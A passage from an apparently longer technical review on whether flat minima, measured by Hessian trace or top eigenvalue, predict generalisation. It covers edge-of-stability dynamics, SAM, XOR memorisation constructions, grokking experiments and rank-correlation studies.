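Functional-SAM's success supports the idea that the logit path was harmful. In a smaller model with 2 million weights, plain Functional-SAM had an evaluation loss of 3.88, compared with 3.91 for SAM and 3.90 for AdamW. Combining it with preconditioning improved on SAM by 0.08 in the table, but preconditioning alone accounts for 0.05 of that, so confidence is not the only problem. At 1.2 billion weights, the combined method still had a lower loss than AdamW, 2.61 compared with 2.63, with the same number of steps but about twice the computation.

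These models saw each batch of text only once, so they had little chance to memorise it, and their training and evaluation losses should be close. The experiment therefore shows that a model can have a low λmax and still predict worse, but it provides little evidence about the generalisation gap. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a model typically sees a small dataset several times. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) reports benefits from using SAM to fine-tune the T5 language models. Singh and colleagues note that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, which may leave SAM less room to lower sharpness by inflating the logits.

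## How the learning rate sets the top eigenvalue

Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by the learning rate η, from the weights. A large η makes sharp minima unstable, so training ends up where λmax is low. Two networks can therefore differ in λmax mainly because their learning rates differed.

### Why steps diverge above 2/η

Take a single weight x with the loss ½ax², which has curvature a everywhere and its minimum at zero. The slope is ax, so one step takes x to

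x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

Every step multiplies the signed distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is between 0 and 2/η, this factor is between −1 and 1, so the distance shrinks. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

For a quadratic loss with many weights, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector, with its eigenvalue in place of a. Training diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is 22.2, and each step multiplies the errors along the two eigenvectors by −0.8 and 0.91, so training converges. At η = 0.11 the threshold is 18.2 and the factor along the sharper direction is −1.2, so an error of 0.01 in that direction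 grows to about 0.38 in 20 steps.

In the two-weight network with loss (x₁x₂ − 1)², the learning rate can change the sharpness of the solution without changing its predictions. A run from (3, 0.1) with very small steps ends where λmax is about 18.4. At η = 0.2, minima with λmax above 10 are unstable, so a run from the same point overshoots the valley several times and settles near (0.58, 1.71), where λmax is about 6.5. The network's output is 1 at both end points.

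### The edge of stability

The curvature of a real network's loss changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked λmax. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. At η = 2/600, λmax rose through almost all of training, which they call progressive sharpening, but never reached the threshold of 600.

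At η = 0.01, λmax reached the threshold of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly while λmax hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. At η = 0.1, the threshold is 20.

Many other networks behaved the same way, including a transformer trained on text. In a VGG image network, λmax rose from about 6 to 2,228 when training approximated infinitely small steps. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. For networks like this one, any practical learning rate leads to the edge of stability.

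The best evidence that the learning rate η controls λmax comes from changing η partway through a run. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, λmax immediately began to rise from about 200 and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300.

The threshold also depends on the optimiser. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises it to (2 + 2β)/η. With β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the threshold is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, lowers it to about 136 at the same settings. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives a threshold of about 38/η for full-batch Adam with its usual settings, which applies to the Hessian after Adam's rescaling. A difference in λmax between two optimisers may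 therefore be weak evidence about the solutions they found.

Not every training run reaches the edge of stability. λmax may rise only slightly in wide or shallow networks, or on easy tasks. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, found that some networks with large initial weights never reached the edge, even after the training loss had fallen below 0.00001. With cross-entropy loss, λmax tends to drop at the end of training as the predictions become more confident.

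### Why training survives, and why small batches end lower

Damian, Nichani and Lee explain in *Self-Stabilization* why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. Moving the weights a distance x from the valley floor along the top eigenvector adds about ½λmax·x² to the loss. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is flatter, so gradient descent also pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and the push grows with x². When λmax exceeds 2/η, the weights swing across the valley by increasing amounts until this push outweighs progressive sharpening. Then λmax falls below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again.

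With small batches, λmax settles below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, attribute this to random differences between batches, which make the swings larger and so strengthen the push towards flatter regions. They derive a gap of

2/η − λmax ≈ ηβσ²/(4α).

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector, α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β is the strength of the push back towards flatter regions (not momentum). Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so training with them ends at a lower λmax.

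Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a quantity they call batch sharpness settles at 2/η in small-batch training. It is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. λmax stays below batch sharpness by an amount that depends on the batch size. This could explain why Keskar and colleagues found flatter solutions with small batches, whether or not flatness made them more accurate.

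### Five ways to change λmax

Large learning rates could still improve generalisation *because* they lower λmax. Kaur and colleagues tested this by varying the training setup and checking whether λmax and test accuracy changed together. They mainly used VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. The runs used a constant learning rate, started from the same sets of initial weights in each setting, and stopped at 99 per cent training accuracy. Small batches had 100 images and large batches had 5,000.

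| Change to training | Batch size | λmax | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Small | Fell | Rose |
| Higher learning rate | Large | Fell | Levelled off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together | 100 to 500 | Fell | About the same |
| Stronger SAM | Small | Fell | Rose |
| Stronger SAM | Large | Fell | Fell slightly or did not improve |
| More dropout | Small and large | Fell | Rose slightly, then fell |
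| Batch normalisation, high learning rate | Small and large | Similar | Rose |
| Batch normalisation, low learning rate | Small and large | Similar or slightly lower | Fell |

With large batches, λmax was close to 2/η, as the edge of stability predicts. Raising the learning rate η from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore cut λmax roughly tenfold, from about 2,000 to about 200. Kaur and colleagues also tried batches of 200, 500 and 50,000 (the full training set). The benefit of a high learning rate faded gradually as batches grew, and sometimes reversed. A version of the network with GELU activations behaved the same way.

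The small-batch runs generally had lower values of λmax, but some were much more accurate than large-batch runs with similar values. This is evidence against the explanation that flatness only helps once λmax is low enough.

Practitioners often raise the learning rate and batch size in proportion, because this roughly preserves test accuracy as long as the batches stay small. With the ratio of batch size to learning rate fixed at 20,000, Kaur and colleagues paired batches of 100, 200 and 500 with learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. Test accuracy was similar for all three, but λmax fell as the learning rate rose. A 32-layer residual network without batch normalisation gave the same result.

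Liao and colleagues' formula may explain this. Gradient noise variance is roughly proportional to one over the batch size, so the gap below 2/η depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. If α and β stay the same, raising the learning rate and batch size in proportion lowers 2/η but leaves the gap unchanged. In this experiment, test accuracy followed the ratio but λmax did not.

Kaur and colleagues varied SAM's radius ρ from 0 to 0.1 at two learning rates. A larger radius lowered λmax at both batch sizes but improved accuracy only with small batches, and the residual network again showed the same pattern. This is some evidence against the idea that SAM works by lowering λmax. Wen and colleagues had proved that SAM lowers λmax when every step uses the full training set, and large batches are closer to that case than small ones. SAM did improve accuracy with large batches once VGG-11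 had batch normalisation, but that result comes from a single run per setting.

Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training, each with probability p. Kaur and colleagues tested it on a network with two hidden layers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. As p increased, accuracy improved up to about p = 0.2, while λmax kept falling beyond that. With small batches and η = 0.1, the solution at p = 0.7 was flatter than the one at p = 0.1 but less accurate.

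The dropout result is the weakest of the five. All the accuracies were between roughly 88.5 and 90 per cent, and switching off most of a network can harm it for reasons unrelated to curvature. Kaur and colleagues also measured λmax with dropout turned off, so their values are for a different loss from the one that training minimised.

Kaur and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation changed accuracy considerably but left λmax similar at most learning rates. This is unsurprising with large batches, because at the edge of stability λmax stays near 2/η with or without normalisation. With small batches and low learning rates, the normalised networks had a slightly lower λmax and were less accurate. For the normalised networks, the researchers measured λmax at eight points between two successive steps and used the highest value, because λmax at the steps themselves can be too low.

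### What the interventions show about cause

λmax and accuracy could be correlated across trained networks because some training choice affects both. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, which complicates comparisons across large collections of models. Kaur and colleagues deliberately varied the training choices and found that several changes that lowered λmax did not improve generalisation, so lowering it is not enough. They also found, using batch normalisation, that accuracy can improve without a lower λmax.

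The experiments do not rule out an effect of λmax on generalisation, because a higher learning rate also changes the noise in training and the features that the network learns. These changes could do enough harm to cancel a benefit from lower curvature. Rescaling a ReLU network avoids these side effects, but it leaves the network's function unchanged, so it cannot show whether flatness helps training choose between different functions.

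The results support the flat minima hypothesis at small batch sizes, and most practical training uses batches much smaller than the training set. Raising the learning rate or SAM's radius ρ lowered λmax and improved accuracy, so a lower λmax predicted higher accuracy among small-batch runs of VGG-11 that differed only in one of these settings. But the learning rate or ρ would have ranked those runs just as well, without the need to compute an eigenvalue.

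The evidence also comes from only a few small image networks and two small datasets, with test accuracies on CIFAR-10 mostly between 70 and 85 per cent. The λmax values come from only part of the training data. Networks stopped at the same training accuracy can still differ in confidence, which affects λmax under cross-entropy.

Kaur and colleagues note that their findings may not apply to the trace. The 2/η threshold applies to each eigenvalue, and Cohen and colleagues found that the next few largest eigenvalues also levelled off near it. The learning rate can therefore limit the largest contributions to the trace, but it does not determine the sum of the many smaller eigenvalues.

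### A case where flatter solutions did worse

In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) report a more direct conflict between flatness and performance on new data. They trained a linear recurrent network to predict the next item in sequences from a noisy linear system. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix. The training sequences had 4, 8 or 16 steps, and the test sequences had 10,000.

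With enough hidden units and suitable data, all the perfect solutions in this setting make identical predictions up to the training length but can differ by any amount beyond it. The experiment therefore isolates the learning rate's effect on which solution training reaches. The runs with η = 0.016 and 0.017 stayed below the edge of stability and performed nearly as well as the best possible predictor on long sequences. Every run that reached the edge did worse there. Among those runs, higher learning rates gave flatter solutions and larger errors.

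The recurrent matrix explains the failures. At the edge of stability, higher learning rates led to recurrent matrices with larger eigenvalues in the directions that affect the output. If such an eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude, repeated multiplication makes its contribution grow exponentially. Kamber and Parhi suggest that solutions whose recurrent matrices have larger eigenvalues can be flatter, and so remain stable at higher learning rates, but they do not prove this.

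Length generalisation is a special case, because the test sequences are much longer than any in the training set. Kamber and Parhi also cite earlier work in which large learning rates helped transformers with longer sequences. Kamber and Parhi's result is a clear counterexample to the claim that flatter solutions always generalise better, but it does not show how often flatness and generalisation conflict in ordinary networks.

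*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) raises the different objection that the weights never settle at the edge of stability, so measuring curvature at one point may be the wrong approach. The paper instead relates generalisation to the dimension of the whole region in which the weights keep moving.

### Critical sharpness in language models

The link between curvature and the learning rate also provides a cheap way to measure curvature. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) define the critical learning rate η_c as the smallest one at which the next training step would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is then

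λ_c = 2/η_c.

The search for η_c doubles or halves a trial learning rate until it has one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives, so it works on models whose Hessians take too much computation to analyse.

For plain gradient descent, the quadratic approximation shows how λ_c relates to the eigenvalues. A step of size η changes the loss by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg, which is zero when η = 2‖g‖²/gᵀHg. Therefore

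λ_c ≈ gᵀHg/‖g‖² = Σᵢcᵢ²λᵢ / Σᵢcᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λmax, and it equals λmax when the gradient lies along the top eigenvector.

With eigenvalues of 20 and 1 and equal gradient components, λ_c is 10.5 and η_c is about 0.19. A single step at η = 0.15 would lower the loss, but repeated steps would diverge because the learning rate limit for λmax = 20 is 0.1. Critical sharpness therefore describes the next step and not the long-run stability of training. In a small network trained with full batches, Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early on while λmax was already rising, then jumped to the threshold 2/η.

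Across the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly released language model with 7 billion weights, critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and a second stage on more selective data. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, which raised the stability threshold. In smaller language models, the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian also fell as the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant, and rose as it decayed. A later checkpoint can therefore be sharper just because its learning rate is lower.

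Kalra and colleagues intend the measure for tracking how curvature changes during training and whether the learning rate is close to causing instability. They also use a variant to choose data for further training. The variant measures how large a step on the new data can be before the loss on the original data rises, which helps them anticipate when the model may lose earlier abilities.

For a mixture of mathematics and general web text, this variant suggested using about 70 per cent web text. In training runs with different mixtures, about 60 per cent gave a good balance between GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. GSM8K scores were highest with less web text and larger learning rates, where training steps raised the loss on the original data. MMLU scores held up best where the steps did not raise that loss. The experiment supports critical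 sharpness as a guide to how far training can move a model, but it did not test whether models with lower critical sharpness have smaller generalisation gaps.

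## When flatness guarantees generalisation and when it does not

The learning-rate experiments compared trained networks that differ in more than their curvature. In a small enough problem, researchers can instead work out which of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly are flattest, and check whether those solutions generalise. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) did this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They found that whether the flattest solutions generalise can depend on whether the hidden neurons have biases, which are constants added to their weighted inputs.

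### The flattest solutions to the XOR problem

Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label y is the product of the first two. The label is +1 if the two match and −1 if they differ, which is the "exclusive or" (XOR) rule. The other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant, but the network has to learn this from n random examples.

Wen and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace and compare only solutions that fit every training example exactly. The residual term is zero at these solutions, so if the loss is half the squared error, the trace is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples.

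Suppose that a single hidden neuron is active on an example, with activation h and output weight a. The derivative of the output with respect to a is h. Its derivative with respect to the neuron's bias is a, and with respect to each of the d incoming weights it is a or −a. The example therefore contributes

h² + (d + 1)a²

to the average. A correct output requires ah = y, so a² = 1/h². The contribution is smallest when h² = √(d + 1), where it equals 2√(d + 1). Wen and colleagues prove that spreading the work over several neurons can't lower it further.

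A network with biases can reach this minimum by memorising. It uses one neuron per training example, with weights that match the example and a bias set so that only an exact match activates the neuron. The network gives the right answer on every training example and zero on everything else. The experiments use d = 30 and n = 100, so there are more than a billion possible inputs and this network gets 100 of them right. The same architecture can also compute the XOR rule perfectly with four neurons, and that solution has the same minimal trace.

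This way of memorising fails without biases. A neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive, and reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of the sum, so any neuron with non-zero weights is active on between a quarter and a half of all possible inputs. It can't respond to just one example. Large weights then add to the trace on many examples at once, so a low trace limits the size of the weights and therefore how much the network can memorise.

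Wen and colleagues prove that if n is at least of order d log d, then with high probability *every* flattest solution without bias terms has an average squared test error of at most order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For comparison, they cite a proof that the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to the training of very wide networks, needs at least order d² examples for the same task.

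They also studied two simplified normalisation layers. The batch version divides each hidden neuron's activation by its typical size over the training set, and the layer version divides all the hidden activations for one input by their combined length. They then trained all four kinds of network using SAM with one example per update, a method their earlier work had shown to lower the trace.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
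|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The proof for batch normalisation needs a specially structured training set, but SAM also succeeded with 100 random examples. The trained network was easy to interpret. In its largest hidden neuron, the weights on the first two inputs were 18.581 and −18.582, while the vector of the other 28 weights had a norm of 0.02.

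In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that solution performed much worse on test data. Its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the training set. The same happened with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In these runs, a lower trace came with worse generalisation, as the existence of flat memorising solutions had suggested it could.

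### Why SAM can succeed when flatness is no guide

The network with layer normalisation is the most surprising case, because it generalised almost perfectly when trained with SAM even though it has both a memorising and a generalising solution that reach the minimum trace, as the network with biases does. Normalisation lets a network lower its curvature by increasing its weights, so Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the size of the first layer's weights and biases limited to 10, and got the same result.

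Minimising the trace can't explain this success, because both of the flattest solutions have the same trace. Something else about the training must have led SAM to the solution that generalises, perhaps its route from the starting weights or a bias towards solutions with some other property. Wen and colleagues do not identify the mechanism. Ordinary gradient descent might have found the same solution, in which case SAM's search for flatness would have contributed little to the success.

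This is another reason not to treat SAM's accuracy gains as proof of the flat minima hypothesis. But flatness may still have mattered in the experiment, since a low trace may rule out many bad solutions while another mechanism determines which of the remaining solutions training reaches.

### Equal traces and the wrong λmax

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) analyses the same XOR task by writing out explicit weights for a network that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising network has one neuron for each training input xᵢ, with incoming weights r·xᵢ, bias −r(d − 1) and output weight yᵢ/r, where r sets the scale. On xᵢ, the neuron's activation is rd − r(d − 1) = r. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one position, which lowers the weighted sum by at least 2r and keeps the neuron off.

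The generaliser needs only four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs. Each has weights of r or −r on those two inputs, zero on the others, a bias of −r and an output weight of 1/r or −1/r. In both networks, exactly one neuron is active on each training example, with activation r and an output weight of size 1/r. Both therefore have the trace

r² + (d + 1)/r².

With d = 8, r² = 3 and 100 training examples, 156 of the 256 possible inputs are unseen. The trace is 3 + 9/3 = 6 for both networks. This equals 2√(d + 1), the lowest trace possible for a network of this kind that fits the training data.

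| | Memoriser | Generaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons used | 100 | 4 |
| Correct on unseen inputs | 0 of 156 | 156 of 156 |
| Trace | 6 | 6 |
| λmax | 0.06 | About 1 |
| Frobenius norm of the Hessian | 0.6 | About 2 |
| Sum of squared weights | 17,133 | 37 |

Harwani proves that the traces are equal and that, with enough training examples, the generaliser has the smaller weights. The λmax values follow from the same construction. In the memoriser, no two examples share a neuron, so their output gradients are perpendicular and the trace splits equally among 100 eigenvalues of 0.06.

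In the generaliser, about 25 examples, a quarter of the total, share each neuron. Their output gradients agree in the parts for the output weight, the bias and the first two inputs, except that all these parts may flip sign together. These parts account for 3 + 3 × ⅓ = 4 of the squared length of 6, so each neuron produces an eigenvalue of about 4 × ¼ = 1. The irrelevant inputs vary in sign from example to example and produce much smaller eigenvalues.

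λmax therefore ranks the two networks in the wrong order. In fact, no perfect solution in this architecture has a lower λmax than the memoriser. The Hessian at a perfect solution is built from one output gradient per example, so it has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. They add up to at least 6, and the largest must be at least 0.06. The Frobenius norm, which Tahmasebi and colleagues proposed in place of the trace, also favours the memoriser.

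The size of the weights ranks the two networks correctly, with the generaliser's smaller than the memoriser's. Rescaling can change the size of the weights, but even when we choose the rescaling factor r separately to minimise each network's sum of squared weights, the sum is about 1,510 for the memoriser and 14 for the generaliser. Harwani concludes that weight decay, not flatness, favours the generalising solution.

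Harwani also uses the example to argue that SAM can speed up the escape from memorisation. Where gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance along the top eigenvector by 1 − ηλmax, SAM in Harwani's approximation multiplies it by

1 − ηλmax(1 + γλmax),

where γ grows with SAM's radius ρ. SAM therefore becomes unstable at a lower λmax. As weight decay shrinks the memoriser's weights, its λmax can rise. Reducing r² from 3 to 0.3, for example, cuts the squared weights from 17,133 to 2,043 but raises λmax from 0.06 to 0.30. The memoriser can therefore become unstable under SAM while it is still stable under gradient descent.

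This explains how SAM could leave the memorising solution, but not why it would settle at the generalising one. At the same r, the generaliser in this example has a higher λmax than the memoriser, so any learning rate at which SAM leaves the memoriser would make it leave the generaliser too.

### Grokking with and without weight decay

Some networks fit their training data quickly but start to do well on new data only much later, sometimes after many thousands more steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It is useful for studying flatness because the same network passes through a memorising solution before it reaches a generalising one.

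Harwani trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, a standard grokking task. The networks had one or two layers and were trained full-batch on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. Harwani counted a run as generalising once both training and validation accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. The SAM runs covered nine values of ρ from 0.01 to 1.25, with five random starts for each. In the table, the first column of results covers all the networks. The λmax columns give averages for the one-layer networks, shown as a range where they varied with ρ.

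| Training | Runs that generalised | λmax, remainder mod 113 | λmax, remainder mod 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAM or weight decay | 0 of 20 | 0.0021 | 0.0017 |
| SAM only | 0 of 180 | 0.00001 to 0.0018 | 0.00001 to 0.0020 |
| Weight decay only | 19 of 20 | 0.055 | 0.16 |
| SAM and weight decay | 179 of 180 | 0.12 to 66 | 0.05 to 6.5 |

None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although they were the flattest overall. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99 per cent did. This is strong evidence that a low λmax is not enough for grokking. However, the average validation accuracy of the networks trained with SAM alone was still between 28 and 45 per cent, when guessing would give about 1 per cent.

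Adding SAM to weight decay usually made grokking happen sooner. The largest speed-up was about fourfold, in a one-layer network on the mod 97 task with ρ = 1, where the average time to grok fell from 11,169 epochs (passes through the training data) to 2,798. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so computation fell by roughly half. In the two-layer networks the best speed-ups were 2.0 and 1.6, which would save little or no computation.

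Flatness may not have caused the speed-up. In the one-layer networks, SAM with weight decay gave a higher final λmax than weight decay alone in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and ρ. SAM may still have made the path to the solution flatter, but final values of λmax can't show whether it did.

### Whether confidence explains the low curvature

The table also casts doubt on SAM as the main reason for the low λmax in the one-layer networks. With neither SAM nor weight decay, λmax was 26 times lower than with weight decay alone for mod 113, and more than 90 times lower for mod 97. A likely cause is the networks' growing confidence in their predictions, which flattens the cross-entropy loss without changing any predicted class.

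*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that in grokking tasks, once a network classifies every training example correctly, its gradients align strongly with the direction that scales up all its logits, so the logits keep growing.

Weight decay limits the growth. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measured confidence by the margin m, where the correct class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). On addition mod 31, the margin levelled off near 18 with weight decay and the AdamW optimiser's usual settings, but kept rising without weight decay.

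At large margins, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵐ, so increasing the margin by 2.3 cuts the curvature about tenfold. If everything else stayed the same, a margin difference of only 3.3 would account for the 26-fold gap in λmax. Other changes in the weights also affect λmax, so this shows only that confidence could explain the gap, though it probably explains a good part of it.

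In the two-layer networks, SAM lowered λmax, which averaged 4.1 and 7.0 without SAM or weight decay, and between 0.0001 and 0.5 with SAM alone. But SAM may have worked partly through its effect on confidence, as Singh and colleagues found in language models.

A second problem for the experiment is that confidence can stop a network from learning at all. When the margin is large enough, the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, and the loss and the gradient for that class become zero. Barron and colleagues put the threshold at a margin of about 16.6 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows more slowly, and their networks grokked without weight decay or any other regularisation.

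The networks trained with SAM alone may therefore have failed partly because of rounding errors, rather than because flatness does not help generalisation. Repeating the runs with a loss that avoids these errors would test flatness more fairly.

The results of Prieto and colleagues also complicate Harwani's alternative explanation. Their networks generalised while the weights grew substantially, so grokking does not require weights to shrink. Harwani acknowledges similar findings with another optimiser and limits the claim about weight size to standard full-batch training with AdamW and SAM.

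### Whether flatness is necessary

Flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation, but Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that a network cannot generalise without it. They use relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss in one layer, here the last, with the size of that layer's weights. A low value means a flat solution.

In a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, this value stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply around when the network began to generalise. A rival indicator, the clustering of examples from the same class inside the network, had already begun to change during memorisation. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues suppressed this clustering in an image network without harming its accuracy.

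They then rewarded networks for being sharp. All the networks still reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy, but validation accuracy fell.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Rewarded for sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and in SST-5, language models grade the sentiment of film reviews. When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, accuracy returned to roughly its ordinary level. On CIFAR-10, the sharpness value fell from about 2,210 to 1.9.

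This intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but it changed more than sharpness. Han and colleagues also raised the learning rate and introduced weight decay when they removed the reward, and weight decay can itself trigger grokking. The reward also encourages large weights in the last layer and uncertain predictions, so it works directly against the ordinary training loss. Either effect might harm accuracy whether or not sharp solutions generalise badly.

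Additional runs in the same study are evidence against flatness being strictly necessary for generalisation. With a reward a tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network stayed sharp, but its validation accuracy was only slightly below 78 per cent. With a tighter limit on the last layer's weights, the network was again much sharper than in ordinary training and reached about 75 per cent.

Harwani also measured relative flatness, where a lower value means a flatter network, and found sharp networks that generalised perfectly. One-layer networks mod 113 trained without SAM or weight decay had an average value of 48 and a validation accuracy of 31 per cent. With weight decay and SAM at ρ = 0.3, the average value rose to about 1,730 and validation accuracy to 100 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because relative flatness also falls as confidence grows, but it suggests that a low value is neither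 necessary nor sufficient for generalisation on this task.

The theory behind relative flatness applies only if small changes to the network's internal features don't change the correct label, and if the features of the training examples are representative of those of new data. In their grokking runs, Han and colleagues found that the features became more representative only as validation accuracy began to rise. So the theory's assumptions are not met while the network is still memorising, and we can't use the theory to predict whether becoming flatter would make the network generalise.

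### Guarantees for multi-index models

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) gives the most general positive result. It covers multi-index models, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions. XOR is an example, because its label depends on only two of the d input coordinates. In the paper, the inputs are random Gaussian vectors instead of lists of +1 and −1, the number of examples n equals the input dimension d, and the two-layer networks have no biases.

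To deal with rescaling, they compare networks after rescaling each neuron to make the trace as small as possible. For ReLU networks whose hidden neurons start with weight vectors of length one, the minimum is roughly

√d · (|a₁| + … + |a_m|),

where a₁ to a_m are the output weights. As in the XOR problem without biases, a low trace therefore limits the size of the weights.

Vardhan and colleagues prove that one class of solutions that generalise badly can't be among the flattest. If the hidden neurons of a ReLU network are nearly perpendicular to the directions that determine the label, the trace is at least on the order of √n times its minimum, however the weights are rescaled. So although rescaling can make a good solution arbitrarily sharp, as Dinh and colleagues showed, it can't make these bad solutions as flat as the flattest ones.

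Their second theorem shows that a solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a small test loss, which shrinks as n grows. This requires that a two-layer network can represent the true rule almost exactly and that the labels contain very little noise. With 5,000 neurons and 500 examples, as in their experiments, the theorem allows noise of order 0.0006 for labels of size about 1.

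In those experiments, the inputs had 100 dimensions. Vardhan and colleagues fixed random hidden weights that were aligned to varying degrees with the relevant directions, then found the output weights that fitted the data and gave the lowest Hessian trace. When the label was a sum of five simple functions, flatter solutions had a lower test loss. The link was weak for a single ReLU function, and it disappeared for a rule that two-layer networks can't represent well.

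Vardhan and colleagues note that the guarantee holds with high probability for a single network, not for all the flattest networks at once. The weights are chosen using the training data, so training could find an exception. Exceptions do exist when there are no more training examples than input dimensions. The inputs are then linearly independent, so we can choose hidden weights that make each neuron active on exactly one training example, even without biases. With suitable output weights, the resulting network fits the data at the minimum trace, but it need not be right on new inputs.

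Two other claims by Vardhan and colleagues are doubtful. They argue that the memorising network of Wen and colleagues depends on the inputs being +1 or −1, and that their own guarantee extends to networks with biases. In 100 dimensions, a random Gaussian input has a length of about 10. If a neuron's weight vector has length one and points in the same direction as that input, its weighted sum is about 10 for that input. For other inputs, the sum is a standard normal variable and almost never exceeds 5. With a bias of −5, the neuron therefore responds to that one input and almost no others. A network of such neurons, suitably scaled, has the minimum trace by the proof of Wen and colleagues, but it outputs zero on almost all new data.

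### The assumptions that make flatness sufficient

The theorem of Wen and colleagues for networks without biases avoids this gap because it covers every flattest solution at once. Together with the multi-index results, it suggests four conditions under which a low trace does imply good generalisation:

- **The loss has a flattest solution.** Ordinary cross-entropy usually has none, because growing confidence keeps lowering the trace. Wen and colleagues use squared error, and extend their results to a logistic loss with label smoothing, which penalises extreme confidence.
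- **The trace is at or near its minimum.** The theorems say nothing about which of two ordinary trained networks will do better if neither is close to the flattest possible solution.
- **No neuron can serve a single example cheaply.** In the XOR problem, removing the biases and training on enough examples ensures this. Most practical networks have biases or other ways to set a threshold.
- **The labels follow a simple rule with little or no noise.** Otherwise the network has to memorise the noise to fit the training data, and even the flattest solution may generalise badly.

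## How well sharpness predicts test error across many trained networks

The theorems about flat solutions cover small networks whose trace is close to the lowest possible value. To test whether sharpness predicts generalisation in ordinary networks, researchers train many networks with different settings, rank them by sharpness and by test error or generalisation gap, and compare the rankings. The first large study of this kind found sharpness among the best predictors. Later studies found that the relationship depends on the training method and that flatter networks do worse in some collections of large models.

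### Kendall's τ

Most of these studies compare rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the sharper network has the higher error and disagrees if it has the lower error. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs).

τ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that sharpness ranks correctly is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

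For example, the four language models of Singh and colleagues mentioned earlier form six pairs. In order of increasing evaluation loss, their traces are 2,687, 3,183, 4,898 and 3,325. Only the last two are out of order, so the trace agrees with the loss in five pairs and τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67, which supports the flat minima hypothesis. λmax agrees with the loss in only two pairs, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 ≈ −0.33, which contradicts the hypothesis.

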